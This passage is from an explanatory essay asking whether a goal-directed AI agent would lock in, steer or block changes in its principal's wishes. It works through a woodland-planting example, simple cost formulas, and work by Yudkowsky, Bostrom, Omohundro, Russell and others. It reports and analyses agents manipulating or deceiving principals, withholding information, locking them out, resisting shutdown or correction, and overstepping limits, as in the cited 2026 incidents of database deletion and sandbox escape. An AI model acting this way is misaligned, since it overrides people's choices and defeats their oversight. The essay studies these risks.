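# Would a goal-directed AI limit how its principal's preferences can change?

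## The question and the wish-granting stories behind it

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions for someone, such as sending messages, spending money or running other software. Philosophers and computer scientists have asked what an agent would do about people changing their minds. If its goal is to give a person what they want, that person's wants are part of the world it acts on, and it may achieve its goal better if those wants stay the same or shrink. Some argue that such an agent would try to keep the wants fixed. Others argue that it would shift them towards wants that are easier to meet, or that no general conclusion follows from the goal alone.

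A landowner might ask an agent to turn forty acres of pasture back into woodland over about fifteen years. The agent has a budget and the authority to sign contracts, and it has to order saplings, hire planters, apply for grants and keep the deer out. In the sixth year, the landowner may miss the open fields, want to sell, or no longer care about trees. If she cancels the project, the woodland won't be finished. An agent that picks the actions most likely to produce a finished woodland will therefore treat her change of mind as a risk, as it does drought and deer.

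The landowner is the *principal*, the person or group whose wishes the agent is meant to serve. The agent is *goal-directed*, meaning that it chooses actions by how well their expected results serve a goal. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, contrasts this with reacting directly to stimuli and with following rules regardless of consequence, so a program that waters the saplings every Tuesday, even when it rains, would not be goal-directed. An *instrumental reason* is a reason to do something because it helps to achieve a further goal. The agent has an instrumental reason to put up fences, even though its goal gives no value to fences themselves.

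*Preference change* means a change in what the principal wants. If the landowner learns that the lower field floods and orders alders for it instead of oaks, her beliefs have changed, but she still wants a wood. She also still wants one if she tells the agent to stop only because her brother, who hates the idea, is standing next to her. Her preference has changed only when she no longer wants a wood. An agent that sees only her messages may be unable to tell whether she has stopped wanting one or is responding to her brother.

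The question is whether the goal of serving a principal's wishes gives a goal-directed agent an instrumental reason to restrict how those wishes can later change. Even if it does, other reasons may outweigh this one. The woodland case suggests that it does because it describes the agent's goal as a finished wood, and an agent with that goal loses something when the landowner stops wanting trees. It is much less obvious that an agent loses anything if its goal is whatever she wants at the time, and much of the disagreement depends on that difference.

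### What the agent might do about a change of mind

The agent could keep the landowner's preferences from changing, or change them back afterwards, which is called *lock-in*. It could also move her preferences towards ones that suit its goal better, which is called *steering*. For example, a landowner who comes to think that five acres of scrub make a good wood is easier to satisfy than one who wants forty acres of oak. Or it could leave her preferences alone and block the new instruction, so that she wants her fields back but cannot get the agent to stop planting.

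Blocking is easier to notice than lock-in or steering, which leave the principal with no complaint to make when they succeed. A principal whose instruction the agent has blocked knows what she wants and knows she isn't getting it, so she can complain to a neighbour or call a lawyer.

Each of the three can happen by gentle means or brutal ones.

| | Honest argument | Selective information | Fostering dependence | Force |
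|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lock-in** | Remind her of the reasons she gave at the start | Leave out news that might put her off the wood | Become the adviser she takes every doubt to | Cut her off from the friends who are changing her mind |
| **Steering** | Make the case for a smaller wood | Report only the troubles of the large one | Take over her choices until she has few wishes of her own | Alter her mood or memory with drugs |
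| **Blocking** | Talk her into waiting a year before she cancels | Don't mention that the contract has a break clause | Be the only party that knows how to wind the project down | Lock her out of the account |

Nobody would object to most of the first column. For example, a good forester reminds a wavering client why she wanted the trees. So whether an agent has reason to limit preference change is a separate question from whether it would do anything wrong, which depends heavily on the means it uses.

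Honest argument is also hard to separate from selective information, even for an agent that means well. Grace discusses an AI that describes the likely outcome of a plan before carrying it out, and points out that the description must leave out nearly everything, because a short conversation can't cover much of a large future. The principal's objections will depend on which details the AI draws her attention to.

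*The shutdown problem*, a philosophy paper on why agents might resist being switched off, lists some of the more forceful methods: agents could disable their off-switches, make promises or threats, copy themselves to new servers, or block access to their power source. All of these are ways of blocking. A threat, for example, may keep the landowner from cancelling without making her want the wood.

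### The Outcome Pump and its Regret Button

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a November 2007 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows how blocking can happen with no hostility anywhere in the system. Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which is not an AI and has no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user can also shift the odds between outcomes by giving them different chances of a reset. In effect, the device multiplies the original probability of each outcome by the chance that no reset follows. If a fair coin has a 99% reset chance on heads and a 1% reset chance on tails, heads gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.01 and tails gets 0.5 × 0.99, so the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

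The user in the story is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is inside. The pump does not take instructions in English, but it has scanners and some pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of the mother so the device can pick out her body, then makes a reset less likely the farther she is from the centre of the building. When they press Enter, the gas main explodes and throws the mother's broken body high into the air, away from the centre of the building.

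The pump's makers added an Emergency Regret Button in case a wish went wrong. Every wish automatically carries a reset chance of nearly 1 for any future in which someone presses the button. This is meant to prevent results bad enough to make the user reach for it. In the story, the user does reach for the button, but a flaming beam falls from the sky and crushes them before they can press it.

The beam follows from the arithmetic. Suppose, with invented figures, that the few seconds after the explosion could go in a thousand equally likely ways. In 990 of them the user presses the button, in nine debris stops them, and in one they don't care to press it. If pressing the button has a 99.999% chance of causing a reset, the combined weight of those 990 futures falls from 990 to about 0.01, while the other ten keep their full weight. Futures with an explosion now have about a hundredth of their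 earlier weight, but in about nine-tenths of what remains, debris stops the user from pressing the button. Whether an explosion still beats an ordinary rescue depends on how steeply the reward rises with distance and how unlikely each event was to begin with. Yudkowsky's story needs a steep reward.

The makers wanted a user with no regrets, but they specified only that nobody presses the button, a condition that a dead user satisfies as well as a contented one. In the terms used above, the beam is a case of blocking. It stops the user from saying they have changed their mind about the wish, but it doesn't prevent the change, which has already happened by the time the beam falls. Strictly speaking, the user's preferences haven't changed at all. They wanted their mother alive from the beginning, and they have found out that they asked for something else.

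The pump would be more likely to produce lock-in or steering if its makers had penalised regret itself. That would rule out futures in which the user lies under a beam and regrets everything. It would still allow a future in which the user is happy with a proper rescue, and also one in which the user has stopped caring about their mother. If the makers penalise only pressing the button, changing the user's mind is just one of several ways of preventing the press, and an unlikely one in the middle of an explosion.

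The pump only reweights what might happen anyway, while a goal-directed agent would reach the same result by predicting the press and planning around it. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the general difficulty. Designers want an AI to pursue one goal while a button is unpressed and a different goal, presumably shutting down, once someone presses it. An AI that cares only about the first goal can foresee that a press would make its later self drop that goal, so it has a reason to keep the button unpressed. Designers also have to avoid the opposite mistake of giving the AI a reason to get the button pressed. Both reasons concern the button, but a person decides whether to press it, and when the agent has fifteen years rather than two seconds, that person's wishes may be the easiest thing to influence.

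### Bostrom's genie and the next command

The pump's user makes one wish, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes a wish-granter that can take another. In Grace's summary, Bostrom's *genie* is an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, while a *sovereign* acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. Grace adds that even an AI that worked in an office and never took over anything would count as a sovereign. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an encyclopaedia entry on AI systems with general abilities, describes the genie as a system that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to be completed with a bounded amount of effort.

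What a genie has at stake in the next command depends on what its goal covers. If the goal is only to carry out the present command, then once the landowner's fence is up, she can ask for anything or nothing and the genie is no better or worse off. But while the work is going on, "stop" is itself a next command, so the genie has something at stake until it finishes. That takes a week if it was told to fence a field, and fifteen years if it was told to grow a wood. A genie growing a wood is, in that respect, hard to tell from a sovereign. Grace, following Bostrom, calls the line between genies and sovereigns fine.

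Bostrom had little trust in the stop command because a genie can ignore the order to stop if carrying out the existing command has become a final goal. Bostrom also considered a genie that cannot disobey a later command, and noted that it could instead prevent anyone from issuing one.

The second genie is more instructive here. An agent that can safely ignore its principal has no need to do anything to her. The enchanted broom in the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, for example, keeps fetching water until the house floods, and does nothing to stop the apprentice from changing his mind. An agent has a reason to control what its principal wants or says only if her new instruction would make a difference, either because the agent obeys instructions or because she can enforce them. Making an agent obedient therefore does not remove the problem, and it may shift the agent's attention from the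 task to the person giving the orders.

The case is different again if the goal spans many commands, for instance if the genie does better the more of its principal's commands it fulfils. It then has a reason to steer what she asks for next, even when the present job is finished, because a command to mow the verge is easier to fulfil than a command to bring back the red squirrel. Whether that reason holds up depends on how the goal counts unmet wishes, and formal models can work this out. Arbital's entry mentions one feature that works against steering. A task-based system can question its user before and during the job, and a principal who no longer wants the project can say so when asked. This works only if the system recognises that there is something to ask about.

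### What the stories are good for

Wish-granting stories are widely used again, mostly to illustrate a neighbouring problem. In September 2026 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan published *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay for general readers. They discuss King Midas, the golem of Prague and Tithonus, who received immortality without youth, and take the lesson to be about the gap between what someone wishes for and what they mean. They begin with three incidents from 2026. An agent ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. An unreleased OpenAI model, given a hacking test, broke out of its isolated environment and into another company to steal the answers. A third agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

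Nobody changed their mind in any of the three. The person who wanted a place in the gym class presumably still wanted one afterwards, but not with those consequences. Schneier and Raghavan describe a gap between what a person says and what she means when she makes a request. Even an agent that understood the request perfectly could later face a different gap, between what the principal intended then and what she wants now. *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment*, an introductory article on AISafety.info, likewise uses Midas and the genies to show people getting what they literally ask for and failing to foresee the side effects. Of the old stories, the golem's is closest to the present question, because the people it guards come to want it to stop. In Schneier and Raghavan's version, it keeps guarding them beyond reason and stops only when someone erases the word on its forehead.

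The stories can show that a device built to satisfy its user could come to work against that user. The Outcome Pump can leave its user under a beam without malice or misunderstanding if it has a literal goal, a wide range of ways to meet it, and a safeguard that measures the wrong thing. Anyone who thinks this could never happen has to find the flaw in the example.

These examples cannot show how often this would happen. A storyteller picks the wish, the device and the ending, and stories in which the wish goes well are rarely retold. The pump selects among all physically possible futures, which no real system does, and it uses a single hand-written measure of success. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence because they happened, but three striking cases do not give a rate when the number of ordinary ones is unknown. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026)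 concede that there is no agreed way to measure how genie-like an AI system is. They propose building a measure from tasks that tempt an agent to misread a request or take an illicit shortcut. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier (2026) expects agents to get better at avoiding such behaviour, as they have at resisting planted instructions. Even a good score on the proposed test would not show how an agent handles preference change, unless some of the tasks had a user who changes their mind halfway.

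In a note added in May 2024 to the post containing the pump story, Yudkowsky also objected that people were misrepresenting the post as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the post makes no such claim and that its example is not literally about an AI. Its point is the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning roughly the length of the shortest full description of everything a person would judge good or bad. In the example, if the wish forbids the pump to explode the building, the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck, and each further patch leaves some other way for the wish to go wrong. Yudkowsky concluded that only a genie that shares all of its user's criteria of judgment is safe. According to the note, in the larger argument about AI this complexity bears on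 what one would have to get a superintelligence to *want*, not on what it could know.

The Regret Button is a detail in a post about something else, and Yudkowsky did not offer it as a theory of how agents treat a change of mind. Schneier and Raghavan attribute the trouble largely to a lack of understanding, writing that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context of a request. They offer no measurement of this, and better understanding might not help the landowner. An agent that understood her very well would see in the fourth year that she was losing interest in the wood, perhaps before she did, and what it did with those two years would depend on its goal.

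## The case that the agent would hold its principal's preferences fixed

An agent that sees the landowner losing interest two years before she says so has time to act. The argument that it would try to keep her interested starts from the older claim that an AI system with a goal has reason to keep that goal.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The altered agent would work against its former goal. An agent that foresees this, and judges possible futures by its current goal, will try to avoid the change. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this *goal-content integrity*. An agent is more likely to pursue its present final goals in the future if it still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom limited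 this to final goals because an agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed exceptions. Omohundro's agent might adopt a taste for retribution and show it to deter attackers. Bostrom's might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will deal with it, or might already have wanted to become more compassionate. A separate objection, about timing, is that an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has that goal to fail at.

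Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the claim into a theorem and found where it breaks down. Their agents can rewrite their own *utility function*, the rule by which an agent scores outcomes. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it install a rule giving every outcome the top score. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future:

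- A "realistic" agent adds up the scores that its present rule gives to each future step, and predicts those steps knowing that its altered self would choose the moves. It leaves the bug alone, because a self that is content with any position would play bad chess.
- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step by whatever rule it will have by then, so it installs the new rule at once.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its present rule but doesn't foresee that a new one would change its moves. It is indifferent to the bug.

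An agent preserves its goal if it foresees the effects of changing that goal and judges them by the goal it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this design realistic and list resistance to modification as its main risk.

### From the agent's goal to the principal's

The theorem covers only changes that an agent makes to itself. Everitt and colleagues set aside changes made by others, such as its creator. This matters because an agent can avoid modifying itself by doing nothing, but a principal's preferences change without the agent's help as she reads, grows older and argues with other people. To hold them fixed, the agent would have to intervene.

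In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) argued that an agent that scores the future by the values people will have then can raise its score by altering the people. To prevent this, Hibbard had the agent score every future by people's current values. But people's values evolve, and Hibbard thought we would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve our old ones. The agent must therefore periodically relearn those values and redefine its goal. The next redefinition may be a loss by the agent's current goal, so Hibbard concluded that the agent might alter its own definition to get rid of the updates.

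Suppose the designers put the updates out of its reach. The agent could then protect its goal from the other end, by keeping people as they are, because an update changes nothing if their values haven't moved. (Whether it would do so depends on the details: *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that judging by people's initial preferences can produce lock-in but need not.)

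Put at its strongest, the argument about principals runs as follows.

1. The agent picks the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Its goal is to bring about what the principal wants now, and this will take some time.
3. The principal may come to want something else before then.
4. If she does, what she wants now is less likely to come about.
5. The agent can make her change of mind less likely, at a cost to its goal that is smaller than the expected loss.
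6. Nothing else the agent could do would serve the goal better.

It follows that the agent will act to keep her preferences as they are.

The first five premises give the agent an instrumental reason to restrict preference change, but they don't show that it would choose lock-in. Blocking the landowner's instructions, or steering her towards a smaller wood, might serve the goal more easily. The argument therefore needs its last premise, which is the hardest to defend in general. The best support for that premise is that a willing principal is useful. A landowner who still wants the wood signs the grant forms, pays the planters and argues with her brother herself. If the agent blocks her instructions instead, it has to work without her help and probably against her opposition.

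The argument also applies only to what the principal ultimately wants. An agent growing a wood for her has no reason to stop her from switching to alders, and it has good reason to tell her that the lower field floods.

### How a change of mind threatens the goal

A change of mind harms the goal only through what it leads to. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if any of an AI system's goals depends on steps that involve its users, then by default the system has an instrumental incentive to "optimize" the users too. The landowner's role in the project gives her several ways to end it.

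A landowner who changes her mind can give her AI new instructions. A simpler version of this case is a button that switches an AI to a different goal, which gives the AI a reason to keep the button unpressed. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an entry by MIRI researchers in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses such a button. The researchers came to regret calling this the "shutdown problem" and would have preferred something like the "preference-learning problem". They were looking for an AI that would take in one more yes-or-no answer from the people it observes and adjust its preferences accordingly. The landowner's new instruction is an answer of that kind.

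The principal can also switch the agent off, or ask its developer to retrain it. Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged, since it can't play chess when it is off. Retraining resembles the book-burning case, with the principal in the arsonist's place. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) say that if operators make a mistake when they specify a system's goal, the system could have an incentive to deceive or manipulate them to keep them from correcting the mistake. They make this remark informally, and the paper's theorems are about a different tendency, seizing resources.

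Even if the agent ignores its principal's instructions and she can't switch it off, she can work against her old wish herself. She might let cattle in among the saplings or sell the land to a builder. The agent can't prevent this just by ignoring her instructions, so it may still have a reason to influence what she wants.

Finally, some of a principal's wishes are about her own future life. She might ask an agent to help her stay a vegetarian, or to make sure she is still playing the cello at sixty. Short of force, the agent can't do either once she stops wanting it. Its job is then mostly to keep her wanting it, and it is hard to say where helping her ends and lock-in begins.

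### When prevention is worth the cost

A small calculation shows when the agent's reason is strong enough to act on. Let *p* be the probability that the principal changes her mind if the agent does nothing. Let *L* be the loss this would cause, as measured by the agent's present goal, and let *c* be the cost of preventing it, in the same units. The agent intervenes when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Bostrom reasoned similarly about one of the exceptions to goal preservation. An agent has a reason to delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference.

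Suppose, with invented figures, that *p* is 0.2, *c* is 5, and cancelling the project in the sixth year would mean a loss *L* of 50 units. The expected loss is 10, which is more than *c*, so the agent intervenes. By the fourteenth year nearly all the trees are planted and would keep growing without the agent, so *L* has fallen to 10. The expected loss is now 2, and the agent leaves her alone. With these values of *p* and *c*, the agent intervenes only when *L* is above 25.

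The loss shrinks in this example only because the landowner would leave the trees standing if she changed her mind. If she would cut them down instead, *L* would increase as the trees grew, and the agent would have the most reason to intervene near the end.

Long projects make lock-in more likely because they give the principal more time to change. If she has a 3% chance of changing her mind in any year, the chance over fifteen years is about 37%. If *L* stays at 50, the expected loss is 1.5 for a one-year project and more than 18 for a fifteen-year one. If locking in her preferences would itself lose the agent 5, it would leave them alone on any project shorter than about three and a half years.

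Irreversibility raises *L*, the loss to the goal if the principal's preferences change. If a landowner pauses the planting, she can start again next spring, and the loss might be 5 units. If she sells the fields for housing, it might be 100. At *p* = 0.2, the expected losses are 1 and 20, so giving up 5 units to prevent the change is justified only when the risk is a sale.

How easily the agent can influence its principal matters just as much. An agent that already writes the landowner's monthly report can leave out the deer damage with almost no effort. If *c* is 0.5 instead of 5, the agent intervenes even in the fourteenth year, when it has little left to lose. An agent with daily access to its principal could therefore have a reason to influence her even on small matters.

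The formula assumes that prevention always works, so it may make prevention look easier than it is. If the agent's efforts would only lower *p* from 0.2 to 0.15, they would save 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units, which is less than the *c* of 5. *c* also has to include the risk of discovery. A one-in-ten chance that the landowner finds out and cancels immediately, with a loss of 50, adds another 5 to *c*, which is enough to eliminate the whole gain in the sixth-year example. An agent that she is likely to catch has more reason to argue honestly or do nothing. Because *c* covers whatever method the agent uses, we can use the inequality to work out when it would intervene, but not whether it would choose lock-in, steering or blocking.

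### A principal who asks to be held to a preference

Some people want protection from their own later preferences. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for that consent, and tells her to regard the man who asks as only his later self. In middle age, he has lost his ideals and asks her to consent to revoking the document.

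Parfit thought the wife might reasonably feel that her husband cannot release her from her promise. On the view of personal identity that Parfit explores, psychological connection, such as memory, character and intention, is what matters in a person's survival, and it comes in degrees. If the connection is weak enough, she can see her promise as made to somebody who no longer exists, much like a promise to a dead friend to look after his children.

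One answer is that an AI agent in the wife's place would be obeying its principal by refusing. He told it how to treat his later instructions while he was of sound mind and knew what was at stake, and an agent that ignored this would be denying him a choice about his own life. The agent need not care who gets the land, since it would have held him to keeping the estates if he had asked for that instead. The agent in the numbered argument, by contrast, would resist a change of mind whether or not anyone had asked it to.

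The other answer is that the agent limits its principal, because the man who now wants the land must live with the refusal. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, supports this by using Parfit's own principles against the example. If only the self who received a promise can release the person who made it, then equally, one self's promises cannot bind another self. The young man broke that rule when he signed away land that his later self would inherit. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife as well, which weakens her obligation. The husband also keeps many of his old memories and projects, so he retains some right to release her.

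Beck's point about the wife may not apply to an AI agent. If the agent has preserved its goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect, it will hold the middle-aged man to his promise as firmly as it did on the first day.

The agent is obeying the young man at the older man's expense, but the young man's request doesn't cover everything the agent might do for his sake. He asked his wife to withhold her consent, which is a form of blocking. He didn't ask her to keep his ideals alive by hiding the estate's accounts from him or filling the house with socialists. An agent that did such things because of the promise would be using lock-in without his permission.

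Parfit also contrasts the nobleman with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can justify refusing him later without appealing to successive selves, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment. Odysseus, tied to the mast, is a similar case. But when nothing clouds a person's judgment, Parfit says, most of us believe that he can always release us from a commitment to him. An agent that has agreed to bind its principal must therefore judge whether the principal's change of mind is considered. If the change would damage the agent's goal, the agent has a reason to decide that the principal's judgment is clouded.

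Such an agent also has a reason to seek the request. It would do best to offer the landowner a contract without a break clause in the first month, when she is most enthusiastic about the wood.

### The wish to stay free to change

Most people would object to an agent that managed their preferences in this way, because they expect to change their minds about some things and want to be able to. This looks like a serious problem for the argument, since an agent that gives people what they want should respect that wish.

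The wish to stay free is itself a present preference, so its effect depends on whether the agent's goal includes it and how much weight it has there. The model adds it to *c* as a further term, *F*, so the agent intervenes only when *p* × *L* is greater than *c* + *F*. In the sixth-year example, an *F* of 5 is enough to stop it. But if the loss were 200 instead of 50, the expected loss would be 40, and the agent would go ahead unless *F* were at least 35. If the agent's goal is only a finished wood and doesn't include the landowner's freedom, *F* is zero however much she values that freedom.

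A designer could also make the wish a limit on the agent, instead of a penalty it weighs against other goals. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses the term *meta-preferences* for preferences about how a system may change a person over time, including how far it may shift what she wants or believes. Under its proposal, these preferences determine which policies the system may follow. An agent under such a limit could not sacrifice the landowner's freedom to save trees, however many would be lost. But someone would have to decide how much influence is too much, since even a forester who reminds a client why she wanted the wood is influencing her.

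The landowner might also say that she only ever wanted a wood on the condition that she kept wanting one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) draws a similar distinction between unconditional and conditional preferences. An agent may prefer to continue a task but prefer to drop it once someone asks. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and continuing would now go against what a person has asked for. If the agent's goal is conditional in this way, a cancelled project need not count as a failure, and *L* could fall to zero.

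The incentive to influence the principal need not be exactly zero, though. MIRI researchers show this with an AI that scores the future by one utility function if nobody presses a button and by another if someone does. Unless the AI expects the same score either way, it has a reason to influence whether someone presses it. If a setback lowers the score it expects when nobody presses, it may do better by frightening the user into pressing. Similarly, after a hard winter that killed half the saplings, an agent with such a goal could have a reason to help the landowner lose interest.

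## The case that the agent would make its principal easier to please

Suppose a landowner wants forty acres of woodland, but a hard winter kills half the saplings and leaves her with twenty. Her agent can replant, or it can get her to want only twenty. If its goal is for her to have what she wants, either will work, and a goal-directed agent will take whichever is easier. People who reason this way expect the agent to steer its principal's preferences, whereas the previous argument was that it would lock them in.

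Let *W* be the cost of meeting her wish as it stands, *S* the cost of shifting the wish, and *V* the cost of meeting the new one. The agent steers when

*S* + *V* < *W*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that replanting and tending forty acres would take 75 units of effort, persuading her to want only twenty would take 10, and tending the surviving twenty would take 15. Changing her preference would then save the agent 50 units. The agent wouldn't even have to make her feel pleased. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, a paper on preference utilitarianism, defines a preference as satisfied exactly when its content comes true, whether or not the person knows it or feels anything. By that definition, once she wants a twenty-acre wood, the surviving twenty acres fully satisfy her preference.

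The comparison assumes that the goal gives a satisfied owner of twenty acres the same score as a satisfied owner of forty. Here the goal is whatever the principal wants when the agent's work is scored. In the lock-in argument, the goal was what she wants now, so an agent that persuaded her to be satisfied with twenty would still be twenty acres short.

### Russell's predictable users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that any AI system that tries to satisfy human preferences might change them instead. One way to satisfy preferences, he says in the World Economic Forum's video interview *What is AI?* (2022), "is to change them so that they're already satisfied". He adds that politicians are pretty good at this. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he describes a gradual version, in which a machine subtly influences a person's surroundings until her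 preferences are easier to satisfy. He compares this to how culture and propaganda mould people's preferences to suit those in power.

Russell's main example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its objective is usually to get as many clicks as possible. The obvious way is to find out what each user likes, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says that such systems will also learn to make users more predictable in what they click on. A user might read about chess, gardening or local politics, depending on her mood. The system can't predict which she will want on a given evening, so she ignores much of what it offers. If a few months of well-chosen videos leave her interested only in one angry argument about local politics, she will click on nearly everything it offers. Each video need only change her interests slightly, because she may see hundreds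 a day.

This user is easier to please, but she doesn't want less, and may want three hours of it every night. A system scored on clicks benefits if she wants a lot of one kind of thing, while an agent that has to pay for saplings benefits if she wants few of them. So "easier to please" can mean wanting cheaper things or wanting more predictable ones, and which an agent would favour depends on what makes her preferences hard for it to satisfy.

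The example is weaker as evidence of what existing systems do. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell says that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", and that the companies hold the data needed to settle the matter. Clicks can also increase without any change in what the user likes. Someone who is shown her first birdwatching video may have liked birds all along and only learned that such videos exist. The argument also requires a system that plans ahead, since one that optimizes only for the next click gains nothing by changing the user for later. The length of the horizon is also important in formal work on influence.

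### Change in one direction

A lock-in agent and a steering agent will behave differently when the principal begins to want something easier or harder to provide. If the landowner begins to think that scrub would do as well as oak, the lock-in agent will try to persuade her to want oak again, because it is committed to her original wish. The steering agent wants her to be satisfied later, so it will accept the change or encourage it. If she begins to want a hundred acres with red squirrels, the steering agent will discourage her, while the lock-in agent may not mind unless paying for the squirrels would leave less money for the oaks.

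The steering agent can make its principal easier to please without suggesting any new wishes to her. Suppose she would have ten changes of heart over fifteen years, five making her wishes one step more demanding and five making them one step less so. Left alone, she would end up where she started. If the agent talks her out of four of the five demanding changes and doesn't interfere with the rest, her wishes end up four steps less demanding. She has still changed her mind six times, and each change was her own idea, so from outside she seems to have plenty of freedom, but she has lost any real chance of coming to want more.

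Counting changes in her preferences therefore won't show whether the agent is limiting her. Forbidding the agent to affect her preferences at all wouldn't solve the problem either. Russell points out that even reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences, and that nobody wants to remain a newborn baby. We generally approve of what university or travel does to people and disapprove of what cults do, but he says we have no good general account of the difference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a good assistant lets a person's values grow and change without manipulating or restricting them. The agent in this example manipulates or restricts her values, depending on which way they are moving.

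### When wanting less is a harm

It is unclear whether the landowner has lost anything by ending up with modest wishes that the agent meets in full. Philosophers were debating this question long before anyone applied it to AI, usually through the fable of a hungry fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fable to discuss *adaptive preferences*, meaning preferences that have adjusted to what is available.

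Richard Holton notes in a preface to a later edition of the book that the fable doesn't quite fit, because the fox is wrong to think the grapes are sour. A fox that simply stopped wanting grapes would have made no mistake, and his desires would be satisfied. If satisfied desires are all that matters, he is as well off as a fox that gets the grapes. Elster rejected this conclusion partly because it seems plain that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

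Yet many people have thought it wise to want less. Stoics and Buddhists have deliberately trained themselves to have desires that fit the world, which Holton calls "perfectly rational character planning". A landowner of seventy might decide, after a winter of worrying about deer, that twenty acres is plenty. It would be odd to say that this had harmed her. Elster distinguished such a person from the fox because she acts on a wish about her own desires when her preferences change, whereas the fox's preferences change through a blind drive.

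Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that this isn't enough, using a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife would rather not wash the dishes, but her upbringing has left her wishing she didn't have such disobedient desires. If she changes her desires to fit that wish, the change seems to count as character planning under Elster's distinction, even though the wish itself may be the result of brainwashing. An agent could exploit the same weakness. If it may change the landowner's wishes only in ways she wants them to change, it has a reason to first change which wishes she wants to have.

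Colburn's own test is whether the influence is *covert*, meaning that it explains the preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. He borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. Some of the audience buy ice cream at the interval and think they just fancied it. If they find out about the adverts, they may still want ice cream, but they must then either have their own reasons or see the desire as an unwanted craving. The influence on the fox is also covert, because he can't go on rejecting the grapes as sour once he realises that he turned against them for being out of reach. A landowner is covertly influenced too if she goes off oaks because her agent keeps every picture of a mature oak wood out of its reports.

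An agent that openly argued for a smaller wood, and admitted that this would save it trouble, would pass Colburn's test. But Colburn claims only that a preference must be free of covert influence to be the person's own, and leaves open whether that is enough. Open persuasion can still be troubling when it serves someone else's ends. Suppose a tenant decides for herself that a leaking roof isn't worth being angry about. Her landlord might instead bring her to the same attitude by openly paying for lectures on contentment, because they cost less than a roofer. If she had reached the attitude herself, she would reconsider it when the damp made her child ill, but the landlord would continue the lectures until she stopped asking for repairs.

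Unlike the landlord, the agent has no rent to collect, and in one sense it works entirely for its principal. But how far it changes her preferences still depends on how hard she is to satisfy, and it has no reason to stop where she would have stopped by herself. It may also leave her preferences incoherent. Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. A landowner who has come to prefer scrub may still want the shade and the owls that made her choose oak. Colburn thinks the difference between character planning and sour grapes does not lie in the content of the preferences. Steering gives this view some support, because a thorough agent could remove her interest in owls as well.

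### From "can influence" to "will influence"

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, extend the prediction to whole societies. They consider AI systems that understand people's intentions and tell the truth, and argue that even these would erode human *agency*: the future availability of worthwhile goals, together with the ability to achieve them. Their argument runs roughly like this:

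1. An intent-aligned system picks the action that it expects people to rate most highly, given what they intend.
2. What people intend, and how they rate things, depends partly on the world around them, which the system can change.
3. People have no reliable way of noticing such a change. They feel in control when events match their intentions, but that feeling can't tell them where the intentions came from.
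4. Complicated people with complicated problems are hard to serve, so the system will find ways to simplify both.

They state the claim more strongly in some places than in others. In a footnote they call the path "necessary" and "not merely a possible one", elsewhere they call it possible and likely, and in the conclusion they say only that such systems "may develop tendencies" to change what people intend.

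The second and third steps show at most that a system *could* change people's intentions unnoticed. The fourth has to show that it *would*, and the formula in the paper doesn't guarantee this. It tells the system to choose the action *a* that maximises

E(*H*(*a*), *I*),

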